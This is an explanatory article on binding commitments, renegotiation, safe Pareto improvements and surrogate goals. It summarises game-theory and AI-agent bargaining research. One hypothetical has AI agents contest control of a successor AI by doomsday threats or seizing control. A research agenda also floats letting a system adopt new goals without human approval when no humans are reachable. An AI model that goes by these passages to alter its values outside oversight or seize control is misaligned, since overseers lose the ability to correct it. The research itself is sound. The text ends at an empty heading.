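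The protocol's hardest problem may be persuading agents to adopt it. An agent that can already make firm threats has little reason to accept a system that weakens them, so adoption would be easier before anyone knows who will have this advantage. The protocol also fails if agents can make equally credible commitments elsewhere. A reader objected that an agent who stood to lose its lead would commit elsewhere. The proposal's defenders replied that the first to commit keeps its advantage, because its decision becomes final first. This reply is convincing for Alice, but Bob might still prefer an outside commitment that she would have to take seriously.

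Users of the protocol could punish agents who commit elsewhere, but doing so also hurts the punisher, so each user would prefer to leave it to others. A forbidden smart contract is also easier to identify than a politician who has staked their reputation on a demand.

An agent could also cheat through a proxy. It could announce its decision and pay a trusted third party to add the random characters and submit the hash. As long as the third party kept those characters secret, nobody could cancel the commitment by proving what the decision was, but anyone who trusted the third party would believe the announcement. Reputation creates a similar problem because an agent might refuse to give way to Alice in order to frighten future opponents. Making everyone anonymous would prevent this but also remove the benefits of a good reputation.

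### Experiments on joint commitment

Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian avoid contradictory conditions by using a simpler kind of conditional commitment. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. The plan is binding only if everyone commits. Otherwise, agents choose their actions freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, but always defected when there was no joint commitment. They also rejected plans in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected. Agents trained independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

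Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian also tested a game in which one player can gain 2 only if the other loses 1. No single-step plan can leave both players better off than the 0 they get without a plan. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, so each gained 1 every two steps. In a public goods game, where each player is tempted to let the others contribute, groups of up to ten agents accepted joint plans more than 99 percent of the time. But the training for that game penalised proposals that made anyone worse off, which made agreement easier.

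Language models can use conditional commitments too. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models in four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, players could let a mediator act for them, and its actions depended on which other players had also delegated to it. For example, a mediator could cooperate for everyone if all the players delegated to it, and otherwise defect. In another condition, players could sign contracts that required payments based on their actions. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

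The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| | All six models | After less successful models decline |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither device** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

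The gains were large, and competition between models increased them. But in every game, full cooperation gave all the players the same payoff, so they had little reason to disagree about what to commit to. The results are much weaker evidence about bargaining, where each side may insist on conditions that favour it. In Zhu and Ganapathi Subramanian's experiments, an agent could not bind itself alone, so incompatible commitments were impossible.

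Without an enforcement device, agents may also disagree about whether they have made a commitment. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three AI models announced their intentions before acting in repeated games. Some models treated the announcements as binding and others as empty talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

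## Renegotiation by mutual consent

Renegotiation means replacing the terms of a binding agreement with new ones if all parties consent. It does not require anyone to have predicted the problem. The baker and the farmer in the earlier berry contract could not plan for a plant disease that neither had heard of, but they can still agree on new terms if it arrives.

Suppose the berries are worth $60 to the baker, the farmer has promised to deliver them for $40, and the disease raises his cost to $120. Delivery would then cost $60 more than the berries are worth to the baker. If the farmer instead pays the baker $50 to cancel, the baker gains $50 rather than $20, and the farmer loses $50 rather than $80.

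In theory, binding terms should do no lasting harm if the parties can renegotiate them. If new information makes other terms better for everyone, nobody has a reason to refuse them, so the parties can bind themselves firmly and fix any mistake later. This argument assumes that the parties know what they would gain, that bargaining takes little time, effort or money, and that the prospect of renegotiation does not change what they do beforehand.

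### Gains that only one side can see

Suppose a customer has ordered a machine and then realises that a different design would be worth 50 more. The change would cost the manufacturer either 10 or 40, with equal probability, and only the manufacturer knows which. The change is worthwhile in both cases.

If the customer makes a single final offer of 40, the manufacturer always accepts and the customer gains 10. If the customer offers 10 instead, the manufacturer accepts only half the time, but the customer then gains 40, for an average gain of 20. The customer therefore offers 10, and half the time a worthwhile change does not happen.

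### Bargaining that costs too much

Economists often assume that well-informed parties will find and share every available gain, an idea known as the Coase theorem. Ronald Coase explicitly assumed that bargaining was free, and Anderlini and Felli's *Costly Bargaining and Renegotiation* (2001) shows what can happen when it isn't.

In their model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus. Before each round, each player decides whether to pay a cost to take part, such as the income they could earn by spending the time elsewhere. If either stays away, they have to wait for the next round. Anderlini and Felli's 1999 working paper proves that the players can reach agreement only if, for each of them,

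discount factor × (surplus − both players' costs) ≥ the player's own cost

Suppose the surplus is 100, both discount factors are 0.9, and each round of bargaining costs A 50 and B 10. An agreement would leave a net gain of 40, but its discounted value, 0.9 × 40 = 36, is less than A's cost of 50, so they never agree. If each paid 30 instead, the total cost would be the same, but they could agree.

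Uneven costs are a problem because A has already paid the 50 by the time B makes an offer. If A rejected the offer and proposed a division in the next round, it would get at most 40 after costs, which is worth 36 today. B therefore never needs to offer more than 36. That is less than the 50 A paid, so A stays away whenever it is B's turn to propose. B can then only accept A's proposals, so A can offer B next to nothing, and B stays away too.

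Even when the costs are low enough for agreement, the game always has another equilibrium in which both players stay away, since neither wants to pay for a meeting the other will not attend. The agreements also depend on wasteful punishments for players who fail to turn up. Anderlini and Felli model a chance to renegotiate these punishments by letting players sometimes forget what happened in earlier rounds. If forgetting is likely enough, the players never agree, however small the costs.

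Anderlini and Felli (1997) argue in *Costly Coasian Contracts* that if one player offered in advance to cover the other's costs, that offer would itself be a contract with its own costs and would face the same difficulty.

The model's prediction that parties never agree is too strong for many real contracts. Boston's highway contracts, for example, were changed thousands of times. The model is more useful as a warning that a party may refuse to discuss a worthwhile change if that party would bear most of the cost of the discussion.

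### Incentives that renegotiation undoes

Renegotiation can cause harm even when bargaining is free and both parties can see the gain. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) gives the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would prefer to cancel the test. But pupils who expect her to cancel it may not study.

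Pay can work the same way. Suppose a worker's satisfaction equals the square root of their pay in dollars, minus 2 if they work hard. The square root makes the worker dislike risk, because each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. A project succeeds 75 percent of the time if the worker works hard and 25 percent of the time otherwise. Success is worth $200 more to the employer than failure. The employer will see the result but not the effort. The worker could get a satisfaction of 10 elsewhere.

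The employer offers $169 for success and $81 for failure, whose square roots are 13 and 9.

| | Average satisfaction from pay | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Works hard** | 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 9 = 12 | 2 | 10 |
| **Does not work hard** | 0.25 × 13 + 0.75 × 9 = 10 | 0 | 10 |

This is just enough to make the worker willing to work hard, and it costs the employer $147 on average. A fixed wage of $100 would attract a worker who makes no effort. Hard work therefore adds $47 to the employer's costs and $100 to its revenue, a gain of $53.

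Now suppose the worker has worked hard but nobody knows the result yet. The risk is no longer needed to motivate the worker, who would be just as happy with a certain $144. If the employer offers a fixed $145, both are better off. But a worker who expects this offer will not work hard, because their pay will not depend on the result.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, prove that if the employer can propose new terms after the worker has chosen how hard to work but before the results are known, no contract can guarantee that the worker will work hard. In equilibrium, the worker works hard only some of the time. The contract offers a choice between a safe wage, meant for a worker who has made no effort, and risky pay, meant for one who has.

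The employer leaves the risky pay in place because it doesn't know whether the worker made an effort. An offer of $145 would also attract a worker who had made no effort and would have settled for $100. A formula in Fudenberg and Tirole's 1988 working paper implies that the worker in this example can work hard at most 87 percent of the time if the employer pays no more than it needs to. If hard work were more likely than that, the employer would gain by offering some insurance. The 13 percent chance of no effort costs the employer about $7 on average, even though the two never renegotiate.

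Fudenberg and Tirole show that the result is nearly the same if workers, instead of choosing at random, differ slightly in how much they dislike effort and the employer can't tell them apart. They also point out that many executives can turn a bonus into stock options, which lets them choose how risky their pay is. This fits the theory, but they offer it only as a casual impression.

The result depends on who proposes the new terms. Two later papers found that the original contract can survive if the worker makes the offer, according to Wickelgren's *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation* (2003). A plausible reason is that an employer may take a request for safe pay as a sign that the worker made no effort.

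### Renegotiation-proof contracts

A contract is renegotiation-proof if the parties will never agree to replace it. Economists can often consider only such contracts, because parties who foresee how they will change a contract can write the final terms into it from the start.

For the same reason, Dewatripont and Maskin argue that renegotiation can only hurt parties whose contract already covers everything that could happen. If a later change would help, they could have included it in the original contract. The case for renegotiation therefore depends on contracts being incomplete, like the one between the baker and the farmer.

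Renegotiation-proofness rules out terms that influence behaviour in advance but would leave everyone worse off if applied, such as the teacher's test. It still allows terms that only one party wants to escape, such as the large group's promise of 60 units to the small group, because the small group would refuse to accept less.

### Commitments aimed at outsiders

Many contracts are meant to influence someone who has not signed them. In *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, Dewatripont (1988) considers a firm that contracts with its workers to keep a rival out of the market. In one version, the firm promises high severance pay. This makes layoffs expensive, so the rival should expect the firm to keep output high and prices low. Suppose the payoffs after the rival enters are as follows.

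| | Firm and workers together | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Output stays high** | 60 | −10 |
| **Output falls** | 80 | 20 |

Severance pay only moves money from the firm to its workers, so it does not change their combined payoff. Once the rival has entered, the firm and its workers can cancel the severance pay, reduce output and share the extra 20. The rival foresees this, so it enters.

Dewatripont finds that such a contract can deter a rival only if the firm or its workers have information the other side lacks. For example, workers who can't tell how badly the firm is doing may suspect that it wants new terms only to avoid paying them. The two sides may then fail to agree, which makes the threat to the rival credible. The same lack of information blocked a worthwhile change in the machine example.

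A firm can also deter rivals by building a larger factory. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* points out that this kind of commitment is harder to undo than a contract, which the parties can cancel as soon as it suits them both.

### The hold-up problem

The prospect of bargaining later can also discourage investment. Suppose a supplier can spend 30 on equipment that reduces the cost of serving one buyer by 50 but is useless for serving anyone else. The investment would create a net gain of 20. But if the supplier and buyer have not agreed on a price beforehand, they will bargain after the supplier has paid for the equipment. If they split the saving evenly, the supplier would get 25 and lose 5 overall, so it does not invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

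A binding price set in advance solves the problem in this case. Even if the parties can renegotiate, the buyer cannot lower the price without the supplier's consent, so the supplier keeps the whole saving of 50 and gains 20.

A fixed price does not help if the investment benefits the other party. Suppose the supplier spends the 30 on a better product, which is worth 50 more to the buyer. The supplier gets none of this gain at a fixed price, and with no price in place it gets 25, which still does not cover the 30 it spent.

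The contract could instead let the supplier, after investing, name a final price that the buyer must accept or reject. The supplier could then charge for the full 50. But if the buyer rejects the price, both will want to renegotiate, and they may still split the gain evenly, so the contract works only if they cannot renegotiate. Merging the two companies would avoid this problem, because the same owner would then pay for the investment and benefit from it.

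### An experiment with delivery dates

Hold-up may be less severe in practice if people think a contract limits what they can fairly demand. Bartling and Schmidt tested this with students in Munich in *Reference Points, Social Norms, and Fairness in Contract Renegotiations* (2015). A seller offered to deliver a product on Wednesday for a set price. The product was worth 100 to the buyer on the right day and 50 on any other, and there was a 60 percent chance that Wednesday would be the wrong day. The seller could then ask for a markup to change the day. If the buyer refused, the seller delivered on Wednesday at the original price.

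A second group bargained without having signed a contract. The experimenters gave each pair the same potential gain, and the same payoffs if they failed to agree, as a pair in the first group. Purely selfish sellers would have asked for about 50 in both groups, and buyers would have accepted.

The 2012 working paper by Bartling and Schmidt reports these results, including those of a third group in which sellers first competed for the contract:

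| | Average markup | Cases with no markup |
|---|---|---|
| **Contract** | 14.9 | 20.7% |
| **No contract, same alternatives** | 27.0 | 9.1% |
| **Contract after competition** | 35.6 | 4.2% |

Having a contract reduced the average markup by 45 percent. Since some buyers had rejected the first offer, the greediest sellers might have been missing from the contract group. But when Bartling and Schmidt removed the highest 12 percent of markups from the group without contracts, that group's average was still 24.3.

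Competition lowered the average initial price from 64.3 to 24.8, and sellers recovered some of the difference through higher markups. Competition did not strengthen the effect of having a contract, although Hart and Moore's theory of resentment and shading suggests it should.

Having a contract also made buyers more likely to refuse small markups. When sellers asked for markups of 25 or less, buyers with a contract refused about 6 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent (1 in 77) for buyers without one. Herweg and Schmidt, whose theory the working paper describes, explain this by loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. A buyer compares the new terms with the old ones and gives more weight to the higher price than to the better delivery date. Bartling and Schmidt also cite a field experiment in India, in which pen wholesalers often refused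 to renegotiate when the other side tried to exploit their commitment to the deal to get better terms.

A contract can therefore restrain greed and still cause people to reject changes that would benefit them. The experiment does not test whether the prospect of renegotiation weakens incentives, because the students knew each other's costs and values and had no effort or investment to make beforehand. *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms* (2021) examines how promises and renegotiation affect people's standards of acceptable behaviour.

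### Water and transport in Latin America

In the 1990s, many Latin American governments gave private companies concessions, which are rights to run a public service for a limited period. Guasch, Laffont and Straub (2008), in *Renegotiation of concession contracts in Latin America*, studied 307 of these in water and transport. Their 2002 working paper reports that the parties had renegotiated 162 of them by 2000, counting only substantial changes. Their 2006 paper, *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America*, reports that these changes came three and a half years after signing on average, although nearly all the contracts were meant to last 20 to 30 years.

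Some of these changes were probably sensible responses to events. Companies asked for renegotiation more often after recessions and currency devaluations. They also asked more often if the contract capped their prices, which left them exposed to rising costs. This remained true when Guasch and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that different kinds of projects had different kinds of contracts.

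Other patterns suggest opportunism. Renegotiation at the companies' request was more common in more corrupt countries and where there was no regulator. A company that has won the bidding can demand better terms, because replacing it would be slow and expensive. Governments can also take advantage of a company that has already paid for pipes or roads. In Pernambuco, Brazil, the regional government cut road tolls without the company's consent shortly before an election.

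A count of renegotiations cannot distinguish those that helped both sides from those that only moved money from one to the other. It is also often unclear who started a renegotiation, since a government may step in because a company is performing badly.

Even the expectation of such disputes raises costs. Guasch and colleagues cite estimates that the risk of opportunistic government action adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the annual return investors require. A 5-point increase means customers must pay about 20 percent more. Taxpayers can lose money too, as they did when Mexico's government rescued a programme of 52 private toll roads in 1997 at an estimated cost of $7 billion to $12 billion.

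### Why a ban is hard to enforce

The parties would gain from a ban on renegotiation if the original terms have to influence behaviour before anyone applies them. Dewatripont and Maskin give an example from lending. Suppose a bad project needs a loan of 100 in each of two years and pays back 150 at the end. It loses 50 overall, so a lender who recognised it would refuse. But after the first year, another 100 will bring in 150, so the lender does better by continuing. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and apply for loans. If the lender could commit to refusing the second loan, these entrepreneurs would not apply.

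The employer and the worker could try to prevent renegotiation by promising to pay an outsider $1,000 if they ever change the worker's pay. But once the worker has made the effort, insurance is worth $3 to them, and the outsider gets nothing unless they renegotiate. All three gain if the outsider accepts $1 to waive the penalty. The house buyer's bet in Schelling's example has the same weakness. Courts don't solve the problem either, because they usually let parties replace a contract by mutual agreement.

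Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that some outsiders might build a reputation for refusing such bribes, and that parties would pay for their services. The parties can also make renegotiation harder in other ways. For example, if the lender has too little money for a second loan, the entrepreneur has to look elsewhere, and a new lender, who knows less about the project, is less likely to fund it. But this also makes it harder to finance good projects that take a long time to pay off.

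A party might also make renegotiation costly to secure a larger share of the surplus. *Strategic Determination of Renegotiation Costs* finds that this can work under certain conditions. In its model, the costs act as a threat and the parties never renegotiate, so the total surplus does not fall.

An effective ban on renegotiation would be worth about $7 to the employer in the earlier example. But suppose there is also a one in ten chance of a surprise that would make new terms worth $100 to the employer. The ban would then cost the employer $10 on average, more than the $7 it gains. An employer who had never thought of the surprise would leave out this cost. An outsider who could never be bribed would also stop the baker and the farmer from cancelling a delivery that costs them $60.

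## Agreeing in advance to make conflict less costly

Two parties who have bound themselves to incompatible demands may be unable to give way, even if both regret it. Another remedy leaves the demands in place and reduces the damage when they clash. For example, when two armies each send a champion to fight in their place, neither side gives up its claim, but far fewer people die. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent but notes that the analogy has important limits.

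A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off whatever their original strategies were. An ordinary compromise does not meet this standard. In a game of Chicken where the driver who swerves gets 2 and the other gets 7, tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 4.5 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, both will refuse the coin toss. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that even drivers who expect to swerve may claim otherwise to get better terms. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this dispute because the parties don't have to agree on what would have happened without it.

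### A dispute over a desert

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine that two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, discover oil in the desert between them. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert. Each commission will raise an army, because an unarmed country gets −5 against an armed neighbour, which gets 5. The table shows the payoffs when both countries are armed, with Aliceland's first.

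| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, two conflicting demands would not lead to war, and each country would get 1 instead of −3. The other payoffs would be the same.

The parliaments therefore tell their commissions to treat a clash as if it were still worth −3, but not to raise armies. They could do this by paying the commissioners according to the table. The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that a clash no longer causes a war.

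The artificial penalty is needed because a commission that counted an unarmed clash as 1 would always demand the desert. Demanding it would get 1 instead of 0 if the other country also demanded it, and 2 instead of 1 if the other did not. Both countries would then get 1, and a country that would otherwise have won 2 would be worse off. Each parliament's instruction must also be conditional on the other parliament giving the same one. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbour.

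The parliaments don't need to know how often the commissions would clash. The arrangement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1 if each commission demands the desert one time in four, as in one equilibrium of the game, and it changes nothing if the commissions would never have clashed.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions are mild for commissioners who care only about their pay. Commissioners who also cared about the oil would take an unarmed clash less seriously than a war, and might demand the desert more often.

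### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one party can reduce the cost of conflict by changing only its own goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests that an agent could add an otherwise meaningless goal, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that goal instead of something that matters.

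Suppose an AI system manages an art collection, and its owner designs it to care about a cheap plaster vase as much as about the paintings. A blackmailer can now demand money by threatening to smash the vase. If the system refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the owner loses only a vase.

This works only if the system is as willing to pay to save the vase as to save the paintings. If it is less willing, the blackmailer will threaten the paintings, and if it is more willing, the owner will lose more money to blackmail. The blackmailer also needs a reason to switch targets, so smashing the vase should be slightly cheaper for the blackmailer than burning the paintings. DiGiovanni suggests a larger difference if the blackmailer may doubt that the system cares about the vase.

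But the target is in a weaker position when a threat would cost the threatener less to carry out. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a fully credible threat would cost the target T and the threatener C, the target pays (T − C)/2. Suppose the system would lose 10 if either the vase or the paintings were destroyed. If burning the paintings would cost the blackmailer 4, the system pays 3. If smashing the vase would cost the blackmailer only 2, it pays 4. Threats that cost less to carry out may also attract more blackmailers.

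The owner therefore has to know roughly what each threat would cost the blackmailer. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies this kind of private information as a major obstacle. An owner who guesses wrong may leave the paintings as the better target or make blackmail more profitable.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study agents that bargain through computer programs that can read each other. Each agent starts with an original program, which sets its demands, and can wrap it in a renegotiation program that works as follows:

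1. Check whether the other agent is also using a renegotiation program. If not, follow the original program.
2. If so, work out what would happen if both agents followed their original programs.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, compare the improvements that the two programs propose.
4. If the proposals match, carry out the improvement.
5. Otherwise, do what the original programs would have done.

In an example from DiGiovanni's research agenda, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. A's original program demands a 50 percent share for its own values. B's program demands 80 percent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so B triggers the device.

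Now suppose both agents use renegotiation programs. These make the same demands as before, but if the demands clash, they propose that each agent try to seize control without using a doomsday device. Let complete control of the successor be worth 100 to an agent, no influence 0, and doomsday −100. If fighting without the device is worth 30 to each agent on average, the new programs raise both payoffs from −100 to 30. If only one agent uses a renegotiation program, B still triggers the device.

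If the agents had a simulation they both trusted, they could do better still by simulating the fight and accepting the result. They would make the same demands, and the winner would be the same as in a real fight.

### When each agent prefers to take part

An agent might refuse to use a renegotiation program for fear of looking weak. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this fear is unfounded if the agents choose their programs independently and each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Agent B doesn't punish agent A if, when their programs don't renegotiate, B's program treats A's renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated A's original one.

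If B is not using a renegotiation program, A gets what its original program would have got. The same is true if B is using one but proposes a different improvement, because both then fall back on their original programs. If the proposals match, A does at least as well as before. So A may gain and cannot lose by using a renegotiation program, even if its beliefs about B's demands are badly wrong.

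The assumption about punishment is plausible for programs that examine each other in detail, since a program that never renegotiates with A has no obvious reason to punish A for being willing to. But DiGiovanni notes that some agents might use a cruder test, such as whether the other side uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against agents that do.

### Choosing among several improvements

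The agents may have many ways to improve on a clash, and they may disagree about which to choose. If A proposes an equal split as the fallback and B proposes 80 percent for itself, their proposals don't match and B still triggers the device. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. They illustrate this with two AI assistants that have to agree on a meeting time.

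| | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each assistant insists on its favourite slot and proposes that slot again as the fallback. They get nothing, although each would have got 1 by giving in. The first assistant could also accept slot 3, or any lottery between slots 1 and 3. Each of these gives the second assistant exactly 1, the same as if it gave in. If the second assistant likewise accepts slot 3 and any lottery between slots 2 and 3, the only outcome they both accept is slot 3, so each gets 1.

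Accepting these extra outcomes does not weaken the first assistant's position, because none of them is better for the second assistant than slot 1. Accepting a coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would weaken it. The toss is worth 2 to each assistant, so a second assistant that would have settled for slot 1 would have a reason to hold out for the toss.

Each program also has to take the other into account when choosing its set. Otherwise, the first assistant might add slot 3 to its set and end up with that slot, even though its opponent would have accepted one that was better for the first assistant.

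Under a similar assumption about punishment, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each agent expects to do at least as well by adding such outcomes as it would without them. If both agents add them, neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded fully to the other's demands. They also show that no higher payoff is guaranteed, because the agents' beliefs can lead them to reject any further improvement.

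This bound is most valuable when conflict is worse than surrender. In the doomsday example, full concession gives B complete control, not just the 80 percent B demanded. The bound protects A from a payoff of −100 but guarantees it only 0. In a bargaining game where an impasse gives both players 0 and either could take the whole surplus, the bound guarantees nothing they did not already have.

### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

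Agents have less reason to avoid a conflict that would do less damage, so they may demand more. Suppose B is certain that A would accept a demand for 50, and believes there is a 60 percent chance that A would accept a demand for 80. The table shows B's average payoff.

| | B demands 50 | B demands 80 |
|---|---|---|
| **A clash leads to doomsday** | 50 | 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 100 = 8 |
| **A clash leads to a fight worth 30** | 50 | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 |

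The milder fallback leads B to raise its demand from 50 to 80. A would have got 50 without the fallback, but now gets 20 by accepting or 30 by fighting. The fallback improves the outcome of every clash but still leaves A worse off, because B now demands more.

A therefore has reason to take part only if doing so does not lead B to demand more. DiGiovanni makes this precise in two ways. Participation independence means B makes the same demand it would have made if A had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence means B makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that A would not take part.

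The difference matters if B can't see A's choice. Suppose B demands 80 because it expects A to use a renegotiation program. B would demand 80 even if A secretly refused to use one, so participation independence holds. But B would have demanded only 50 if it had known that A would refuse, so foreknowledge independence fails. If A refuses without B knowing, there is a 40 percent chance of doomsday.

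Participation independence makes taking part worthwhile for A, since refusing would not lower B's demand, but it does not ensure that A is better off than if nobody had thought of the remedy. Foreknowledge independence offers more protection, though DiGiovanni says the precise argument for requiring it is less clear. He also notes that the 2024 paper's program for proposing sets makes its fallback offer too freely, so opponents have little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

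### Checking that the other side will comply

Renegotiation programs require unusual openness, because A has to know both what B's program will do and what it would have demanded if A had behaved differently. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might be easier to verify, because an opponent may only need to check that an agent's goals have changed. The goals of a person or a government would still be hard to verify.

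*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) proposes commitments that others can check by watching what the parties do. The parties first play a "token game", in which they only announce their moves. They have agreed in advance what they will actually do after each pair of announcements.

Their 2026 paper applies this to a version of Chicken in which B can also concede, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never concede without an agreement, because swerving is always better for B. But the players can agree in advance that B will sometimes concede and A will pay B.

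| Announcements | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **A dares, B swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays 3 |
| **A swerves, B dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays 4 |

Each new payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so each player's options compare as they did before. The players should therefore announce the moves they would have made in the original game. Observers can check the payments and use a public lottery to decide whether the players crash, without knowing how either player thinks.

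The drawback is that a clash has to remain harmful. The commissioners in the desert dispute had their own reasons to avoid a clash, even though it did their countries no harm. Here, the players bargain for themselves, and they would dare more often if a clash did not harm them.

Token games also can't improve every game. In one version of Chicken, each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The double swerve already gives the largest possible total, so each driver's 6 has to stay the same. Stretching the scale around 6 would lower the payoff of 2, and compressing it would lower the payoff of 7, so the crash has to stay at 0 too. Payments between the drivers don't help.

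Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that selling an outsider a bet on the result of the token game makes improvements possible in nearly every game where the total payoff can vary. In tests on randomly generated games, their new methods found larger improvements than earlier methods did, and found them more often. Payments between players were especially helpful. But random games may not resemble real disputes, and an outsider might hesitate to bet against players who know more about how they will act.

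### A gap in the justification

Another objection, which Oesterheld raised and DiGiovanni's agenda restates, is that an arrangement can be better for everyone than the default and still not be the best choice for each party, because other options may be available.

The unarmed arrangement is better than letting the two commissions bargain with armies. But Aliceland might do better still by publicly ordering its commission to demand the desert with an army, whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission sees this order and has no order of its own, it refrains from demanding the desert, and Aliceland gets a payoff of 2. The arrangement's advantage over bargaining with armies does not explain why Aliceland should prefer it to this order.

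One reply is to look for changes that improve on any original strategy, as renegotiation programs do. Aliceland could keep its rigid demand and add a clause that makes a clash less harmful. But it still needs a reason to add the clause before knowing what Bobbesia will do, and whether it has one depends on the conditions for taking part. Another reply is that an agent should adopt a surrogate goal before deciding what else to commit to, though this only helps agents that have not already bound themselves.

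### How early commitments close off the remedy

Suppose A commits early to demanding 50 percent and to rejecting any special arrangement if B refuses. A can then never use a renegotiation program, even if B is willing to use one. If A instead commits only to the 50 percent and leaves open what to do about a clash, it can add a milder fallback later without lowering its demand.

The agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes how even a sensible precaution could have the same effect. AI developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the system adopt one without approval when it cannot reach any humans. This exception would need careful wording, since a system might misjudge whether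 it could reach anyone or whether a new goal qualified.

An early commitment about how to bargain can also discourage others from taking part. If the art collector adopts the surrogate goal first, the collector already cares about the vase when deciding how to bargain, and has as much reason for caution as before. If the collector decides how to bargain first, knowing that any threat will later target a worthless vase, the collector may take greater risks. Opponents who foresee this may refuse to threaten the vase instead of the paintings.

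DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any special effort. He still thinks the risk of losing that option justifies preparing for it, because a conflict between such systems could be so destructive. He also warns that trying to change how AI models bargain could have serious side effects, so he wants to focus on clear failures of reasoning.

The Center plans to test how AI models respond when a user asks for a commitment that would rule out these remedies. It also wants to test whether models suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help, and whether they gather relevant information before making a high-stakes commitment. DiGiovanni expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of such cases and that results from current models may not apply to later ones.

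The evidence so far is mostly anecdotal. DiGiovanni reports that current models are generally poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they help with some tasks. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and found that the models tended to fix on extreme positions regardless of their bargaining power or the context, while people adapted. This suggests that models may make incompatible demands, but the study did not test whether they would bind themselves in ways that rule out a milder fallback.

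## Leaving an agreement at a price

Parties can agree in advance on a decommitment penalty, a sum that one party pays the other to be freed from the agreement. The party that pays does not need anyone's consent, so the two do not have to renegotiate. Unlike a contingency contract, the agreement does not have to list the events that would justify leaving.

Suppose a seller earns 20 and a buyer 40 from a contract. The seller can fill only one order, and there is a 20 percent chance that another customer will offer one worth 150. If the contract is fully binding, the seller has to turn that order down. The table shows what happens if either party can leave by paying 50.

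| | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside order (80%)** | 20 | 40 |
| **Outside order (20%)** | 150 − 50 = 100 | 50 |
| **Average** | 36 | 42 |

The buyer and seller both do better than under the rigid contract, as they would with any penalty between 40 and 130. Below 40, the buyer loses when the seller leaves, and above 130, the seller would rather keep the contract.

An exit price also works for events that neither party imagined. If the baker and the farmer had agreed on an exit price of $30 and an unknown disease had then struck the crop, the farmer could have paid the $30 instead of losing $80 on the delivery. The baker would have received $30 instead of the $20 he expected to gain from the berries. To set that price, they needed to know roughly what the berries were worth to the baker, but nothing about plant diseases.

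### Waiting for the other side to leave

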